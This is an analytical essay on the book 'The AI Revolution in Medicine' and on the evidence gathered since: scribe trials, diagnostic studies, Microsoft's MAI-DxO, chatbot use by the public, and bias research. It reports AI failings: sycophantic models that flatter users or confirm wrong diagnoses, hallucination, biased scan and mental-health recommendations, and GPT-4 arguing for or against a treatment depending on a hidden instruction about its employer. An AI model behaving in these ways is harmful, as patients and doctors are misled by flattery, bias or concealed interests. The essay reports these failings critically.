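He was right that no single trial could approve GPT-4 for everything, but a hospital doesn't use a model for everything at once and can run a randomized trial of one use, such as drafting replies to patients' messages. The comparison with a trainee is also incomplete, because a bad trainee harms the patients on one ward, while a flaw in a model can affect every hospital that uses it. The company can also change the model after the supervisors have approved it.

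The authors wanted to persuade readers that testing should begin as soon as possible "on the widest possible scale", and that work on the broadest possible access should also begin right away. These aims conflict if testing finds serious harm after millions of people have started using the tool. Altman conceded in the foreword that researchers and regulators would ideally deal with GPT-4's errors before wide adoption, but he agreed with the authors that doctors and nurses wouldn't wait.

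In his first chapter, Lee asked whether GPT-4 should need a license and whether governments should regulate it, but left both questions open. Kohane insisted that nobody should use GPT-4 in medical settings "without direct human supervision". He and Goldberg asked for guardrails that would not keep the benefits from people who needed them. Shaywitz noticed that none of the three seriously considered a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and others had just proposed.

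These are reasonable positions, and they make it hard to argue that the book ignores the risks. The prologue gives a different impression, because Chan and her colleagues use GPT-4 daily although their hospital does not condone it, and nothing goes wrong.

### Reception

Most early reviewers liked the book, and several knew the authors. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended it "especially for the skeptics" in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023). He told readers that the authors had been given advance access with no editorial controls, and repeated the 90% exam score as an example of their findings. Shaywitz, who called the book "engaging and timely", lectured in Kohane's department, had led a project with Lee, and moderated the launch event.

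In *"The AI Revolution in Medicine"* (2023), the patient advocate Dave deBronkart ("e-Patient Dave") called the book by far the best on the subject. He disclosed that he had once worked with Goldberg. He was most impressed by a point Kohane had made in a talk, that half of humanity has no access to a doctor. For those people, the right comparison is between GPT-4 and no care at all. This weakens the case for waiting until GPT-4 performs as well as a good physician, but it is still necessary to find out whether its advice does more good than harm.

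Tyler Smith, who runs a health data company, reviewed the book on the health technology site HIStalk (*Book Review*, 2023). Unlike the critics of hype, he found it too tame and wanted "a more radical prognostication", though he otherwise shared its optimism.

Greenspun, though friendly, was the one who tested a claim. Weinstein had said in the book that GPT-4 could reduce waste by helping patients understand their options. Greenspun told GPT-4 he had a lump on his head, then added a headache, a night of drinking and waking up on a tile floor. GPT-4 never suggested waiting a few days, and its advice to see a doctor grew more urgent. He predicted that GPT-4 would raise demand for care and therefore costs. This is another anecdote, and urgent advice may be right for someone who may have hit his head and passed out, but it illustrates how a model trained to be cautious could increase spending.

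### Company research in scientific form

The sharpest public criticism of Lee's laboratory that spring was about a different work, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long paper that Bubeck, Lee and twelve colleagues posted on March 22, 2023. *Sparks* argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of a system with general human-level intelligence. In May, *The New York Times* quoted Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, who called the paper an example of big companies using the research paper format for publicity. Sap pointed out that its authors had described their own approach as subjective and informal.

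Sap's criticism also applies to Lee's chapter 3, on whether GPT-4 understands what it reads. Lee gave it published questions that other researchers had designed to expose the limits of language models, including questions about right and wrong from a project called Delphi. He reported that it answered all of those correctly, but he described no scoring procedure and no independent graders. He then concluded that the tests "fail to prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding". This carefully worded conclusion is true, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 does understand. Sap wasn't a disinterested critic either, since he had helped create Delphi.

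That November, Augustin Toma and colleagues addressed the industry in general in a *Nature* commentary, *Generative AI could revolutionize health care — but not if control is ceded to big tech*. They warned that hospitals could come to depend on models that outsiders can't properly evaluate and that a company can change or withdraw when it suits its business. They wanted health institutions and researchers to develop open models together. Lee and his coauthors had run into such a change with Davinci-3, and an open model would have let other researchers repeat their conversations. But it would not have supplied the missing trials, and many hospitals lack the money and staff to run their own model.

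The argument over authors with a stake in their subject returned in August 2026, when the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. They argued that AI working alone will probably outperform doctors, even those assisted by AI, and that human supervision may make its results worse, whereas Kohane had called such supervision indispensable in 2023. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* acknowledged that *JAMA* had not hidden the authors' identities, but objected that it had done nothing to warn readers of the possible bias, and quoted the writer Kent Anderson, who called the piece "basically an ad in editorial clothing".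 The piece's opponents had interests as well. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, insisted that doctors must stay involved. The physician Robert Wachter had written a book whose thesis the *JAMA* piece attacked by name. He mostly disputed the piece's arguments, and in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) he printed a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. Wachter agreed with them that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thought they undervalued what doctors do for patients beyond diagnosing them and choosing treatments.

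## The authors' 2025 review of their predictions, and the trials since

Two years after the book came out, Lee returned to its predictions in his podcast, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*. The authors had considered a second edition, but Lee thought it would be too painful to write. He interviewed 20 guests instead. In two of the eleven episodes, from May and August 2025, he and his co-authors, Goldberg and Kohane, discussed what they had got right and wrong.

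Microsoft Research produced the podcast. Its guests included Bill Gates, an Epic executive, a Microsoft colleague of Lee's, and Bubeck, who had left Microsoft for OpenAI. Lee's board seats linked him to two more guests, the head of the Mayo Clinic and a student at the Kaiser Permanente medical school. The school's dean had picked the student, and Lee wondered aloud whether that choice had given him "a skewed view". Other guests were more independent, such as Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist known for research on bias in medical AI. The authors had little reason to exaggerate their mistakes on a company podcast, so their concessions are more credible than their praise.

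### What the authors conceded

Lee's concession about evidence came closest to the critics' case. In the May episode from Microsoft Research, Goldberg asked whether the big AI companies were watching for harm from their models. Lee replied that when he and his co-authors wrote the book, the best evaluation available was a score on the medical licensing exam, and that evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper in the last two years". He called this a big issue.

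He also said they had missed sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Kohane had trusted Davinci-3 more because it readily disagreed, but in spring 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. If a doctor asks a model for a second opinion and it confirms a wrong diagnosis, the doctor is worse off than if they had never asked. Lee doubted that developers could ever fully remove the problem in medicine, where many decisions are guesses that also depend on a patient's values.

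Lee said hallucination rates had fallen dramatically in the basic models, but that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were "at least at the moment" hallucinating more. OpenAI had reported the same thing a month earlier, when its reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on a test with questions about public figures. Lee's concession was soon out of date, since OpenAI reported much lower rates for GPT-5 that August.

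Goldberg thought AI was probably making health care less equal, because the people using it were better off and better connected. She also admitted that on regulation the authors had "totally punted to the AI". Lee had expected far more use of AI to double-check for errors such as wrong doses.

They went further in the August finale from Microsoft Research. Lee said the book had been "maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he had never considered the whole care team or health system. It had also emphasized diagnosis and included little about how AI might affect medical specialties. Goldberg knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening patients' path through the system or making doctors more efficient. Kohane said he would be surprised if any health system could measure an overall gain in quality from it. Goldberg and Gates had both expected AI to be used more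 by then among the half of humanity without decent access to care, which the book had presented as one of its most promising uses.

But the authors still argued from examples. In the finale, Kohane described how his former student Atul Butte, a prominent medical researcher, was diagnosed with a rare tumor while the authors were writing the book. Kohane gave GPT-4 the diagnosis and the tumor's mutations and asked about treatment. Its response was that the mutations didn't fit that tumor, and Butte's doctors later changed the diagnosis and the therapy. Kohane concluded that it would be "moral malpractice" not to run a relative's cancer genetics past GPT-4. The example is impressive, and checking a diagnosis against a list of mutations is a sensible use of such a model. But it has the same limits as the story about the nurse's hand pain, and Goldberg and Kohane then complained that nobody was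 systematically collecting cases where AI helped and where it didn't.

### AI scribes

Lee's main prediction in 2023 was that AI would relieve doctors of paperwork, and hospitals have adopted AI scribes quickly. He admitted in May 2025 that this was "not a hugely risky prediction", because many clinics already employed human scribes. Goldberg had heard from doctors who no longer wrote notes at home in the evening. Kohane said that trials had shown no time savings, and suggested that the doctors in them had been unusually careful because they knew someone was monitoring them. He said that when nobody is watching, people check such tools much less, "for the better and for the worse".

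Two randomized trials appeared late that year in *NEJM AI*, the journal Kohane edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or a control group that worked as usual. They measured the time doctors spent on notes over two months, using the records system's logs. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5%. Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors using either scribe reported somewhat less exhaustion, but also occasional significant errors in the notes.

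These results don't fit Kohane's explanation very well. The researchers monitored both groups of scribe users the same way, and one group still saved time. But the trial doesn't prove that Nabla is the better product, because the margin of error for DAX included a saving of about 9%. Doctors used each scribe in only about a third of their visits, so the averages probably understate what a regular user would gain.

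In the other trial, Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave a scribe made by Abridge to 66 clinicians in stages, in random order. The clinicians reported less burnout and spent roughly half an hour less a day on documentation. The two trials support a modest version of Lee's prediction, though the product sold by his employer had the weaker result.

If Kohane is right that doctors save more time once they stop checking carefully, that is a problem for his own advice in the book to "trust but verify". A UC San Diego study of AI-drafted replies to patients, which Kohane discussed on the podcast, is consistent with this. The drafts were longer and friendlier, but doctors who reviewed them properly spent about a fifth longer reading and no less time replying. In Lee's 2023 article, GPT-4 falsely reported that Meg had denied feeling suicidal, the kind of error a doctor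 in a hurry would miss.

### Diagnosis with and without a doctor

In the podcast, Bubeck cited a study in which doctors alone were about 75% accurate, ChatGPT alone 90%, and doctors with ChatGPT 80%. He didn't name it, but the figures resemble those in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a smaller gain than Bubeck remembered and one that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers prepared, scored about 90%. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation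 funded the work, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was a coauthor.

Kohane attributed the result to the effort a doctor has to put into giving the model the right context. The researchers had pasted in each case whole, while many of the doctors typed in short questions as if they were using a search engine. He and Bubeck concluded that AI should listen in the background and speak up when needed. That may be right, but it was a new product idea. The trial had tested roughly what the book recommended, which was that a doctor consult GPT-4 and judge its answers.

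A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was more favorable to GPT-4. In it, 92 doctors decided what to do next for a patient, such as which test or treatment to choose. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, though they took about two minutes longer per case. Both trials used written cases, so neither shows an effect on patients.

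Newer models have done even better on their own. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. HealthDay (2026) reported that in another 2026 study, by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the possible diagnoses. Lee had recommended that doctors use GPT-4 to make such lists.

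### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The largest claim since the book came from another part of Microsoft. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the work for errors. With OpenAI's o3, the system solved 80% of a set of very hard cases published in NEJM, while the doctors in the comparison solved 20%.

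Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or the doctor then had to ask questions and order tests. A second model had the full case file and gave only the information they asked for. If they ordered a test that wasn't in the file, it made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that they were on the wrong track. A third model judged the final diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of the second model's replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

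The 21 doctors were all generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They were not allowed to use search engines or language models, because the answers were online. Fortune (2025) noted that they also had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The best of them solved 41% of the cases.

*Science* published a revised version on October 22, 2026, and this time some of the doctors could use references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system solved 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors without them. References therefore reduced the system's lead from nearly four times the doctors' score to a little over twice. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored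 47%.

The panel itself seems to account for little of this. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the complex cases, so Microsoft's system added about four points. The system added nearly 15 points to the later GPT-5.5, but it made little difference to either model on the emergency cases.

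The advantage over the doctors is too large for the rules alone to explain, and it would be strange to call the result hype. But specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and the study included neither. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 version and noted that none of the complex cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint. They therefore couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there, which is a serious gap for a tool that clinics might one day use for every patient.

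Lee did not co-write the 2025 version, which has 15 authors. Horvitz and Lungren, who had both taken part in the Stanford test of GPT-4, did. Lee credited the work to Microsoft AI, the division run by Mustafa Suleyman, and on the podcast he said only that the system could get "some impressive results" on very hard, rare cases. The system is evidence for Lee's general optimism, but it comes from his then employer, and we can learn little about GPT-4 from it.

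Microsoft next plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that researchers would study how well the system sorts emergency patients by urgency. Patients who agree to take part will receive their usual care and also talk to the system, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'. This is a careful way to start with real patients, but the study can't show whether the system makes them healthier, because its advice won't affect their treatment.

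### Patients on their own

In their book, Lee and his co-authors also hoped that GPT-4 would help patients directly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this with later models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, or whatever source they would normally use. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, helped fund the study.

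The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. The control group did at least as well on both. Many users left out important symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

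The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might take more trouble over the conversation. The three models are also old now. But a lack of medical knowledge in the models wasn't what held people back, so more knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, though better questions from the model might.

### Bias and hidden instructions

Lee's clearest admission about risk was that he and his coauthors had discussed bias in the book but had either "underplayed it" or not understood how large the problem could be. In January 2024, *The Lancet Digital Health* had published a study of racial and gender bias in GPT-4 by Travis Zack and colleagues. Butte, Kohane's former student, was a coauthor, and Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg funded it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people, it made nearly all of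 them Black. When they gave it cases that differed only in the patient's race or sex, it recommended advanced scans about 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones.

The problem has persisted in later models. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, again changing only the description of the patient. They reported in *Nature Medicine* that the models recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labeled as rich. For some groups of LGBTQ patients, the models suggested mental health assessments six or seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

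Kohane disagreed with Lee on the podcast. He said he had no way to measure the biases of 100,000 doctors and no practical way to change them, whereas he could measure a model's bias cheaply and at least partly correct it. His claim about measuring doctors' biases is too strong. In 1999, NEJM published a study in which 720 doctors watched actors play patients with chest pain, and their referrals differed by the patient's race and sex. But Kohane is right that testing a model is far easier, and Zack's study is a good example, though developers still have to do the testing and fix what they find.

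Kohane was more worried about whose values a model expresses. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), he and several colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a boy who was short, though not abnormally so, with growth hormone levels at the low end. When they told it to act as a pediatric endocrinologist, it made a good case for giving him growth hormone. In a separate session, they told it that it worked for the insurance company, and it argued against the treatment. Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist himself, thought the insurer's answer was better because the drug adds only a couple of inches over many years in such children. It also costs tens of thousands of dollars a year.

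A human expert might also argue differently for different employers, but a patient usually knows who employs the doctor. A company can put an instruction like this into a product where neither doctor nor patient sees it. Checking for hallucinations wouldn't help, since both answers could rest on true statements. Kohane expected business pressure to make this worse. He said that many hospitals lose money and MRI scanners are profitable, so a hospital has a reason to want a model that recommends scans. This risk resembles the conflict of interest that critics see in Lee, except that the stake would be built into the advice.

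### "Compared with what?"

Kohane gave his strongest answer to the critics in an October 2024 NEJM article, *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*. On the podcast he argued that we should compare AI with the medicine people get today rather than with "the medicine we imagine we have". He said the largest health system in Boston had closed its primary care practices to new patients, and even its own trainee doctors couldn't find primary care. Someone with a rash who faces a six-month wait for an appointment can't see a good doctor instead of using a chatbot. Doctors also make mistakes, so critics who count only the model's errors are judging it by a standard that no clinic meets.

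This is a fair point, and it rules out some criticism of Lee, such as the claim that any hallucination makes a model unfit for use. But supporting it requires finding out what a particular group of patients would do without the AI, giving the AI to some of them and not others, and seeing who ends up healthier. For the person with the rash, the alternative might be a pharmacist, a web search or waiting. Bean's trial comes close to this design, because its control group used whatever they normally would, and participants using chatbots did no better. Microsoft's study doesn't, at least for patients in rich countries, because it compared the AI with a lone generalist, and those patients would normally see a specialist about such a case. Its comparison is more realistic for a remote clinic.

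The most encouraging evidence of this kind comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It covered nearly 40,000 visits, in some of which clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterward. OpenAI had a stake in the result, but the study compared AI-assisted care with the care those patients would otherwise have had.

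Kohane made his argument on the condition that AI not cause systematic harm that nobody notices. His example was a model that sets the dose of a drug 20% too high, so that complications rise from 1% of patients to 5%. To catch such errors, he proposed MedLog, a record like an aircraft's black box that would store the exact version of the model, the data it received and the context of each decision. Without a record like this, a hospital could correctly find that AI had improved its care on average but not notice that thousands of patients were getting the wrong dose.
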